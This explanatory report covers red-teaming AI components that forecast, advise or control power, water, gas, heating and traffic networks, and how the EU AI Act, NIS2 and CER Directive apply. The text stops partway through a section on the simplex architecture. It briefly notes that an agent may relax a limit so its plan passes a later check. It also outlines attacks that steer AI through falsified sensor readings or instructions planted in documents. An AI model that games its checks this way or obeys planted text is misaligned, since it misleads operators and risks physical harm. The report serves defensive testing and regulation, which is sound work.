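# Red-teaming AI safety components in power, water, gas, heating and traffic networks

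## How AI is used to run utility and traffic networks

Power, water, gas, district-heating and road-traffic networks run on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that measure and move physical equipment. Engineers have long used statistical models in this work. Operators are now adding machine-learning models that forecast demand, spot faults and advise staff, and researchers are building models that would issue commands themselves. Some of these models count as safety components, which EU law defines roughly as components that serve a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Red-teaming tests a system by having people or programs act as an adversary and try to make it cause a defined harm. In these networks that harm is physical, so it helps to understand first how software decisions control the equipment.

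### From sensor to switch

In a hypothetical example, a solar farm sits near the far end of a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a few hundred homes. Solar output raises the line's voltage, so on bright days the control room limits the farm's output. Later in the afternoon, an operator wants to lift the limit.

The decision starts with a measurement, such as a voltage reading. The sensor passes it to a remote terminal unit, a small field computer, which sends it on to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that gathers measurements from a network and carries operators' commands to it. Because readings are noisy and some never arrive, software performs state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of the network from the available measurements. Suppose the meters around one junction show 100 units of power flowing in, and 60 and 46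 flowing out. If losses are negligible, inflow should equal outflow, but the readings differ by 6 units. If all three meters are equally trusted, the least-squares estimate moves each reading by 2, to 102 in and 58 and 44 out. On a network with many more meters than the estimate requires, a reading far from the estimate marks its meter as suspect.

The estimate then reaches the control room. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), transmission grid operators must at all times keep every line below the load at which it overheats, keep voltage within a safe range, and balance generation against demand. Other software proposes how to meet those requirements cheaply. The operator approves the solar release, SCADA sends the order to a field controller, and the solar farm's electronics raise their output. For a different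 order, the last device might be a breaker. In a water, gas or heating network it is usually a pump or a valve, and on a road it is a signal controller in a cabinet at the junction, which takes readings from vehicle detectors and changes the lights.

Each stage relies on the output of the one before it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to bad data going into its dispatch software. Some of these problems could escape its rule-based checks for more than six months. These were pricing errors and did not involve an attack, but a wrong voltage value can pass from stage to stage in the same way.

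### Where AI enters the chain

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in six other countries, describes where AI is used along this chain. At the lowest level, sensors mostly supply data for training models. Some modern field controllers run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance load or hold equipment in a known safe state. At the SCADA level, predictive models are used to look for early signs of equipment failure. One level higher, they forecast maintenance needs and give operators recommendations. Language models typically run still further from the equipment, on the business network, and may work on data exported from the operational technology systems.

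Most AI in utility and traffic networks informs people rather than controlling the network directly. CISA urges caution with direct control because a problem can escalate before operators notice. It tells owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

The consequences of a successful attack on an AI system depend on the system's role in the network. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the power engineers' professional society, lists them for each use of AI. A corrupted forecast leads to the wrong generation schedule and reserves. A corrupted security monitor lets another attack pass undetected, and a corrupted assistant gives engineers bad recommendations. A corrupted autonomous controller can take an unsafe action itself.

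### Three kinds of model

A predictor turns data into a number or a label, and a person or another system acts on it. ERCOT runs two predictors live. One forecasts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers with flexible loads. Both forecasts extend two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven machine-learning models, with a neural network as an additional source for some extreme weather. ERCOT was also developing a machine-learning detector for pricing anomalies. None of these tools operates breakers directly, but if the battery forecast is too high, operators may count on energy that is not there.

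A reinforcement-learning controller learns by practising on a simulated network. At each step it observes the network's state (flows, voltages, which lines are in service), acts, and receives a score. Over many runs it learns a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, that earns a high total score. The French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions on controlling power grids this way in 2019. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the competitions' simulator into a standard benchmark with the help of several European grid operators. A controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps, which takes more than 8,000 decisions. It can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside substations, or change what generators produce.

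AI is attractive for rearranging substation connections because there are so many options. By the benchmark's formula, a substation with seven connected elements can be rearranged in 55 ways, and a large one can be rearranged in over 65,000. Human operators still make these changes by hand, guided by past practice, because no method finds the best arrangement at scale.

The score deserves a closer look, since it is where safety gets in or doesn't. In RL2Grid it has the form

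R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The first term rewards each step the grid stays up, the second falls when lines are overloaded, the third falls when the controller spends money, and the Greek letters are weights. A policy can therefore accept an overload if doing so keeps the grid up for long enough or saves enough money. The benchmark also has versions with explicit safety constraints, but Marchesini and colleagues concede that training methods often handle limits on the total violation over a period more easily than limits that apply at every moment, as real line limits do.

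All of that is research on simulated grids. In its paper, ERCOT lists reinforcement learning among the techniques it might use, not those it uses now.

The newest kind of AI used in these networks is the language-model agent that calls engineering tools. For example, an engineer asks in plain words which power lines would overload if a certain one failed. The language model interprets the question, picks a power-flow solver (a program that computes the flow on every line), runs the case, reads the result, perhaps runs a second case, and writes an answer. The solver does all the arithmetic. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, find this division of work in several prototypes, among them GridMind, X-GridAgent and PowerChain. Another prototype, Grid-Agent, proposes repairs for voltage and overload violations, tries them in an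 isolated copy of the network model, and can roll them back before anyone accepts them.

Leaving the calculations to a solver avoids the language model's unreliable arithmetic, but the solver will still compute the wrong case if it is given one. Al-Refai and colleagues note that current systems often check whether a proposed plan is feasible, but have no proof that the agent cannot take an unsafe step along the way.

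An agent's behaviour is also harder to predict before use. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with equipment that engineers can freeze and test. A reinforcement-learning controller takes in a fixed list of numbers and chooses from a fixed set of actions. An agent's behaviour on a given day depends on what it has read, what it remembers and which tools it has. If it finds no solution within the limits, it may relax one of them, and its solution will then pass a later check against the relaxed problem.

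Companies use AI agents for offline planning, where the agents don't directly control equipment. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses them for parts of the studies that decide whether a new power plant can connect to the grid, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Amazon Web Services, which supplies the agents, claims that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours. Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions, so a mistake by an agent has to get past an engineer before it can affect the grid.

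In July, Emerson (2026), a maker of control systems, announced five agents built into its Ovation platform for power and water plants, to be released in phases. One can explain why a steam turbine's start-up sequence has stalled and recommend a correction on the operator's screen. Emerson says operators always stay in command. Two other projects are still research. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to evaluate AI aids for grid operators in its own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. An agent for local distribution grids has just won a federal research award, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

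Zhang and colleagues argue that agents can't usefully stay in these limited roles. They say an agent that does only part of the dispatcher's job is ineffective, so operators must hand over the whole process from goal to switching order. Duke's experience is evidence against this, if the supplier's figure is right, because preparing data is a small part of the job and apparently worth paying for. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the few existing energy prototypes carry out that whole process only on a simulator.

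There is still pressure to give AI more authority. ERCOT envisions language models recommending emergency measures such as load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. On any ordinary reading, an operator who accepts a language model's recommendation to shed load has made a safety decision with its help.

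### What makes a command unsafe

An unsafe command is an order, or accepted advice, that takes the physical network of wires, pipes or vehicles outside its safe limits. It is unsafe regardless of who sent it or whether the message was valid.

| Network | Example of a command | Physical result that makes it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Disconnect a line while its neighbours are heavily loaded | Power shifts to the neighbours, which overheat and sag towards the ground |
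| Water | Stop a pump during high demand | Pressure drops so far that dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes |
| Gas | Raise the outlet pressure of a regulator station | Pressure exceeds what pipes and appliances downstream can hold |
| Heating | Raise supply temperature beyond the pipes' rating | A joint fails and releases scalding water |
| Traffic | Cut the gap between one green light and the next | Vehicles or pedestrians are still in the junction when crossing traffic starts |

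Return to the feeder and give it numbers. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so on a 230-volt supply 1.00 means 230 volts. Say the upper limit is 1.05 (241.5 volts) and the line now stands at 1.04 (239.2 volts). The operator approves a release of solar power that will add 0.02:

1.04 + 0.02 = 1.06, or 243.8 volts, which is above 1.05.

The command is unsafe even though it is correctly formed, it comes from an authorised person, and the solar farm carries it out exactly. The line's voltage could rise by only 0.01 before reaching the limit. If voltage rises roughly in proportion to the power released, half the release would have brought it just to that limit. An hour earlier, when the line was at 1.02, the full release would have raised it to 1.04 and done no harm.

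No list of forbidden orders can catch this, because the same order can be safe at one hour and unsafe at the next. Judging the order requires the true state of the network. If the sensor shows 1.02 when the line is at 1.04, even a competent operator, model or automatic check will predict a value of 1.04 after the order and approve it.

A value of 1.06 is unlikely to cause casualties, because limits include a margin and protection equipment that works independently of the AI may disconnect the solar farm first. Defining the term by the limit rather than by injury lets testers measure a crossed limit on a simulator, long before anyone is hurt.

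### Accident, steering and intrusion

The same bad release can come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

An AI system may fail by accident, because a sensor has drifted or because the weather is unlike anything in a forecasting model's training data. Better maintenance and retraining help prevent such failures.

An attacker may deliberately steer the AI into causing harm by altering a voltage reading or planting text in a document that a language-model agent will read. The AI then reaches the wrong conclusion and uses its legitimate authority to act on it. Ordinary access controls may not flag the order, since it comes from the system that is supposed to give it.

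An attack may also be an ordinary intrusion, in which the attacker steals an operator's login and sends a harmful order directly, without having to fool a model. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite the coordinated attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 as evidence that adversaries can cause physical damage through computers. Those attacks would have been possible on a network with no AI.

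In practice these categories overlap. Altering a sensor reading may first require an intrusion, while planting text in a document may only require someone to accept the document. They are also hard to tell apart afterwards. Physics-based monitoring can detect abnormal voltage, but Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that it often cannot determine whether the cause is an attack, a fault, a wrong setting or the weather.

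### How red-teaming differs from other tests

An accuracy test of the check on solar releases would replay last year's requests and count the mistakes. Suppose the check decides 9,990 of 10,000 requests correctly. That figure is useful for estimating accidental errors, provided next year resembles last year, but it is a poor measure of how well the check resists deliberate steering. The ten mistakes may have something in common, and an attacker who works out what it is can recreate those conditions and get a wrong answer every time.

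Robustness testing goes further by making conditions worse, for example with noisier sensors, missing readings or a heatwave. Testers usually don't choose the disturbance to defeat the particular system, though some robustness tests do search for the small change in input that most disrupts a model. Even these tests tend to show only that the model produces a wrong output, not whether that output would have got past the operator and changed the voltage.

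Penetration testers try to get from the internet to the office network and from there to SCADA, and they report which attempts succeeded. A network could pass this test with no findings and still run an AI agent that follows instructions hidden in a contractor's PDF.

A red team works backwards from the harm an attack could cause. It first writes a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can alter and what resources they have. For the feeder, the attacker might want to push the voltage above 1.05, with general knowledge of the network, the ability to change one sensor's readings, and a week to try. The owner may give the team access to that sensor, because the test is about what an attacker could do with it. The team then attacks the whole chain of model, estimator, automatic checks and operator, and succeeds only if an unsafe command gets through. A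 failed attack is evidence only about an attacker with these capabilities, so one who could change three sensors would need a new test.

CISA lists AI red-teaming among the regular checks even for an AI system that predicts maintenance needs and can only read operational technology (OT) data. It also wants AI testing to start on purpose-built test equipment and, as the AI matures, move to more realistic non-production systems, including real controllers connected to a simulated process, before the AI is connected to a live network.

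## What the EU AI Act requires of safety components in critical infrastructure

Unlike CISA's advice on testing, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding. Its heaviest duties apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and some of those duties concern deliberate attacks. They don't start until 2 December 2027, and they will cover fewer systems in utility and traffic networks than the phrase "critical infrastructure" suggests.

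The Act splits duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a network company an AI check on solar releases, like the one on the feeder described earlier, the software firm is the provider and the network company is the deployer. If the network company builds the check itself, it is both.

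### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which particular uses of AI are high-risk. Point 2, critical infrastructure, covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating. AI inside certain regulated products, such as cableways or radio equipment, can also be high-risk under Annex I.

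These requirements apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A relay that trips at a fixed voltage does not infer, and neither does a safety gate (an automatic check outside the AI that approves or blocks each proposed action) if engineers wrote all its rules by hand. Such a gate may be the most important protection on the feeder, but on its own it is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't regulate it.

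The software must also be a safety component under Article 3(14), either because it has a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says infrastructure is singled out because a failure could threaten lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. It describes these components as systems, such as water-pressure monitoring, that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to run.

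The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) turn this into something closer to a checklist. Under the draft, an AI system in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, and does so by directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity:

1. It detects situations that may directly lead to physical harm, such as abnormal behaviour in the network.
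2. It detects that maintenance or an inspection is due, where skipping the work could directly lead to harm.
3. It prevents harm, for example by stopping an operation from starting when it detects something abnormal.
4. It controls or limits possible harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs.
5. It reduces the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop.
6. It controls or supervises another system that has a safety function.

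Systems that only inform, organise or optimise don't qualify as safety components. Providers should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway. This rule matters most for tools that only advise operators.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. Even final guidelines would only be the Commission's interpretation, and a court could read the Act differently.

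### The operator has to be on a list

The draft's test considers who operates the software as well as what it does. Article 3(62) of the Act defines "critical infrastructure" by reference to the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, a 2022 law on keeping essential services running, which uses the term for an asset, network or system that is necessary for providing an essential service. The European Commission reads the reference more narrowly. It considers an AI system to fall under point 2 only if its user is a critical entity, an operator that a member state has designated under the CER Directive.

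The same pressure-control software can be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at the next, even if their pumps and pipes are identical. Road traffic software is high-risk only if its user is a designated road authority or operator of intelligent transport systems. A public body doesn't qualify if traffic management is a non-essential part of its work, so a small town that runs a few dozen traffic lights may well fall outside the high-risk category.

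This reading is open to challenge, because the CER definition covers any asset necessary for the service, whether or not its owner is on a list. A list gives operators a clear answer, but providers have to classify a system before they sell it and may not know which customers are listed. The Commission replies that providers can choose to build to the high-risk standard for all customers. A critical entity can also demand compliance in its purchasing terms without revealing its status, so in practice compliance depends a good deal on whether the buyer asks for it.

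### What falls inside and outside

An AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights accordingly is high-risk under the draft, provided a designated operator uses it. Its failure can put crossing streams of vehicles in the junction together. (Recital 55's description fits it badly, because the infrastructure could hardly run without its signals, but the draft has no doubt about the result.)

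An AI system that forecasts electricity demand to help a grid run more efficiently is not a safety component, because other systems handle the core safety functions. ERCOT's demand forecast would probably not be one either if it were used in the EU.

The draft also excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, such as a decoy system for luring intruders or a monitor that searches network traffic for malware. Recital 55 supports this exclusion. A corrupted security monitor can hide another attack, but its maker has no obligations under the high-risk rules if security is the monitor's only purpose. AI in the nuclear-specific parts of a power plant is also excluded because other EU law covers those parts, but AI in the plant's ordinary electrical components could fall under the high-risk rules.

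Some of the draft's examples do not fit easily with its list of functions. The six functions include detecting that maintenance is due, yet the draft excludes a maintenance predictor for gas pipelines from the class because separate safety systems keep working. It includes cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of an electricity site.

A high-risk system remains high-risk if the provider only adds a human approver, because its purpose hasn't changed and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The Act exempts AI that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that improves work a person has already finished, but a provider who relies on this exemption must document why it applies. The Commission treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it extends this to AI agents. A vendor who sells a language model, a power-flow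 solver and a switching tool as three modules would therefore have to classify the combination.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It adds a definition of "safety function" to Article 3(14) of the AI Act. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. The provider determines the intended purpose, so whether a component meets this definition depends heavily on the provider's own description of the product.

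The Omnibus also adds three paragraphs to Article 6, which sets the classification rules. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1c) concerns only regulated products under Annex I.

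The change may narrow the class less than the European Union suggests. An AI system sold to cut a water company's pumping costs has efficiency as its stated purpose, but if it can stop a pump during high demand, its failure could contaminate the supply, and Article 6(1b) would bring it back into the class. The Commission's draft treats optimisers as outside the class because they lack a direct protective function, but the draft is two months older than the Omnibus, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict. The change does create a gap for property damage. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so an optimiser whose worst failure would destroy an unmanned transformer may fall outside the class, even though Article 3(14) still mentions property.

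The new wording applies in stages. The new definition took effect when the Omnibus entered into force, because Article 3 belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applied. The additions to Article 6 start with the other high-risk rules. In the Official Journal text, that means 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives only the later date. Until the high-risk rules apply, the earlier start of the new definition has little effect, because being a safety component carries no high-risk duties yet.

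Both dates are later than first planned. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recital extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, so a company that sells the first unit of a signal controller in November 2027 could go on selling identical units for years without meeting the new requirements. The recital doesn't say whether retraining a machine-learning model on new data counts as a significant design change. If the provider intends the system for public authorities, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. This deadline covers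 a city's road authority but not a private water company.

### Who has to do what

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged by the Omnibus. This is right for the duties most relevant to attacks, because the Omnibus does not change the text of Articles 9, 14 and 15. The provider is responsible for most of the work.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
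|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Finds and reduces risks throughout the system's life, and tests it before release | No separate duty |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Writes it before release and keeps it current | No separate duty |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people who have the authority to do so |
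| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Makes the system resilient to faults and attacks | Uses the system according to its instructions |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Checks the system against the requirements | No separate duty |
| Monitoring (Articles 72 and 26) | Collects and analyses data from the system in use | Watches the system, warns the provider of risks and suspends use if necessary |
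| Serious incidents (Articles 73 and 26) | Reports them to the national authority | Tells the provider at once, then the authority |

Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For the check on solar releases, one sensible metric is the unsafe-approval rate, the share of unsafe requests that the check approves. The provider chooses both the metric and the threshold, since the Act doesn't specify either.

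Article 9 also tells providers to consider intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It isn't obvious that this includes an attacker. Someone who falsifies a voltage sensor is not misusing the AI in the ordinary sense, since the operator is still using it exactly as intended. Article 15 fills much of this gap. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack:

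- data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the data that trains the model
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component
- adversarial examples, or model evasion, in which the attacker designs an input to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information that should stay secret

The same list ends with "model flaws", which is less an attack than a weakness that an attacker could use.

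The Act does not name two attacks that matter a lot in these networks. One is prompt injection, which is text placed in material that a language model reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. This omission is probably harmless, because a hidden instruction in a contractor's PDF can reasonably count as an input designed to make the model err, which the Act does cover.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers false data injection, which means altering measurements so that a system forms a wrong picture of the network. On the feeder, an attacker who makes the sensor show 1.02 instead of 1.04 can get the AI check to approve the unsafe release, even though the model's answer is correct for the data it received. The general duty to resist manipulation might still apply, but the provider can object that the vulnerable part was the utility's sensor and not the AI system. A careful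 provider would test for this anyway, but a less careful one could use that objection to justify leaving the test out.

Article 14 has a similar problem. It requires a design that lets people override the system and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But an operator whose screen shows 1.02 has no reason to override anything, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often operators catch errors caused by an attacker.

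### Who checks the provider's work

Under Article 43, the provider of an AI safety component for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance through "internal control", comparing its quality system and technical documentation with the Act's requirements. According to a recital of the Omnibus, outside bodies currently assess only biometric AI among the Annex III systems. If an AI system also falls under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure in those laws, which may involve an outside body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III.

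National authorities can ask for the technical documentation. Annex IV requires it to describe the testing methods, metrics and cybersecurity measures, and to include dated and signed test reports. Adversarial test results fit naturally in this documentation, but an authority may not read them until after something has gone wrong.

Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This applies only to the extent that the product's formal declaration covers those requirements, so a provider shouldn't be able to check for outdated software libraries and ignore adversarial examples.

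The Omnibus also helps providers get the access that good testing needs. A provider that builds on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The exemption for makers of free and open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose AI models. A vendor of grid agents can therefore ask its model supplier for help with testing, and a refusal to agree terms can now lead to a fine.

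A critical entity that turns a general tool into a safety component becomes its provider and takes on all of the provider's duties. The tool's original maker normally has to hand over its documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A water company could therefore be responsible for proving the safety of a model it can't examine.

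Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it under a written plan. The EU dropped the idea of a compulsory template, so the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty concerns harm that has happened, so no report is due if a red team gets the AI check to approve an unsafe release on a simulator. The same seems to be true of a real attack that protection equipment stops in time. The provider may have to fix the flaw, but other utilities with the same product won't necessarily hear of it.

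National authorities will supervise AI safety components in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of many AI systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company, but not those in critical infrastructure. If a large AI developer sells a grid agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office will oversee the model and a national authority will oversee the agent.

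### Does the Act require red-teaming?

The EU AI Act does not explicitly require red-teaming for safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the whole EU market. Their providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, and the annex on their documentation gives red-teaming as an example. These duties have applied since August 2025. Article 15, which covers safety components, contains no such instruction. This is unlikely to be an oversight, since the Act names the method for other products.

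There is still a decent argument that some attack testing is unavoidable. Article 15 requires resilience to attack, and Article 9 requires tests that show compliance with the other requirements, including Article 15. A test without attacks cannot show that resilience, even if the system scores high accuracy on last year's requests.

The Act requires evidence of resilience but does not require red-teaming, and it leaves the provider to decide how hard to look for weaknesses. The provider might prove mathematically that no change to a single reading, within some range, can flip the check's decision, or it might apply a technical standard once there is one. If it chooses to attack its own system, it can replay a fixed set of known bad inputs and stop there. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 requires an adaptive attack, a much harder test in which the attacker designs or changes the attack to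 beat the particular defence. Nor do they require testers from outside the company.

Article 55 requires the developer of the model underlying a language-model agent to test that model for systemic risks such as large-scale misuse. A company cannot rely on this testing to show whether a planted instruction can make its agent propose an overload on one feeder. That depends on the agent's tools, its permissions and the checks around it, and the model's developer may never have seen any of these.

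The high-risk rules also fall short of requiring a full red-team exercise because they apply to the AI system, while a red team attacks the whole chain around it. The provider controls only part of that chain, and the deployer, which controls most of the rest, has no duty to test under the Act.

### The missing standards

Technical standards could settle much of this. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the standard has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. A good cybersecurity standard could set out which attacks to try, what the attacker may know and how to report the results.

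Only one of the standards for high-risk AI systems has been published so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development.

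A quality-management standard covers how a company organises its testing, but not how strong the tests should be. Providers who want to be ready for December 2027 have to design their attack tests now and hope the tests will meet the eventual standards. Waiting is cheaper, and the rules for older systems give providers another reason to wait.

### What NIS2 and the CER Directive add

Two directives from 2022 put duties directly on operators, the area where the AI Act is weakest. EU countries implement the directives through national law, so details vary by country.

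The NIS2 Directive is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important sectors, including energy, water and transport. Any critical entity under the CER Directive automatically counts as an "essential entity" under NIS2, the more closely supervised of its two categories. Essential entities must manage risks to all the network and information systems they use to provide their services. This duty covers SCADA, sensors and intrusion detectors whether or not they involve AI, so it also covers the false voltage reading for which a provider could deny responsibility under Article 15. Essential entities must also have procedures for judging whether their security measures work, and must manage the security of their supply chain. After a significant incident, an operator must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after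 that notification.

NIS2 doesn't make red-teaming a general duty either, but it lets supervisors order security audits and scans of essential entities. An operator would also have trouble defending procedures that leave out an AI agent with access to switching tools. For a regulator who wants the whole chain tested, NIS2 is probably a better legal basis than the AI Act.

The two reporting systems may overlap. A utility that builds its own AI is a provider, and if it already reports incidents under an equivalent EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The utility could then report an AI failure that overloads a power line to the cybersecurity authority but not to the authority responsible for AI.

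The CER Directive covers everything else that can stop an essential service, such as floods, sabotage and accidents, and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Critical entities must assess their risks at least every four years and take measures to prevent, withstand and recover from disruptions. These might include a way to run pumps or signals by hand, which also limits what an attacker gains by corrupting the AI. EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to designate their critical entities, and each entity has nine months after being notified to finish its first risk assessment. If countries met that deadline, operators will be writing their assessments in the first half of 2027, before providers have to supply systems that meet Article 15.

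## The case for independent protection and mathematical proof

The AI Act lets providers choose how to show that a safety component resists attack. A long-standing view in safety engineering is that trials of the AI are the wrong source of that evidence. Engineers fit a boiler with a relief valve that opens at a set pressure, whatever the burner is doing, rather than trusting the boiler because it has never burst. People who hold this view would likewise put something simple and well understood between a control-room AI and the equipment, prove mathematically what they can about the AI itself, and use test results only as a supplement.

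### How little a clean test record shows

Suppose testers send 300 unsafe solar releases to the AI check on the feeder, and it blocks all of them. If the check's true unsafe-approval rate is p, the chance of n correct blocks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs the answer is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the check approves fewer than 1% of unsafe requests, and they can't say anything stronger. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

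Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A simulator might finish those overnight, but the main objection is that the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the same mix of situations the check will meet in service. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, and 300 random trials will almost certainly miss a weakness that affects one request in a million. Retraining the model also resets the count to zero, because the earlier runs tested the old version.

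### Protection that ignores the AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. The main device in IEC 61511 is the safety instrumented system, which consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve. At a gas regulator station, such a system could close a shut-off valve when outlet pressure exceeds its limit, regardless of the control software's output. Designers keep the safety system as separate from the normal controls as they can.

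The standards grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For functions needed no more than once a year, the grade depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions needed more often or continuously, it depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
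| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

By the 3/n rule, 300 clean trials would just reach the edge of SIL 2 in the middle column. To show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, testers would need 30 million hours (more than 3,400 years) without such a failure.

Engineers reach these figures by calculation instead. Say a simple pressure trip suffers hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 per million hours, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A hidden fault will on average have been there for half a year, so the probability that the trip fails when needed is roughly

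0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009,

which falls in the SIL 2 band. The input comes from field experience with many copies of a simple part that wears out in familiar ways. Software doesn't wear out, so for software the standards rely on strict development methods, and a good failure rate alone doesn't earn the grade.

If an attacker steered the gas station's AI into ordering excessive pressure every day, harm would follow only if the trip had already failed. The trip fails 2 times per million hours, or about once in 57 years, so harm can't happen more often than that. As long as the attacker can't reach the trip, this limit doesn't depend on the AI's reliability, and nothing a red team discovers about the model could change it.

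Electricity and traffic networks have their own protective devices, which are covered by other standards. For example, relays can disconnect a solar farm, and monitors set a junction's lights flashing if conflicting streams of traffic get a green light at the same time.

### How a trusted controller takes over

A trip prevents the harm by cutting something off. The simplex architecture intervenes earlier and keeps the system running. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, traces it to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee is safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

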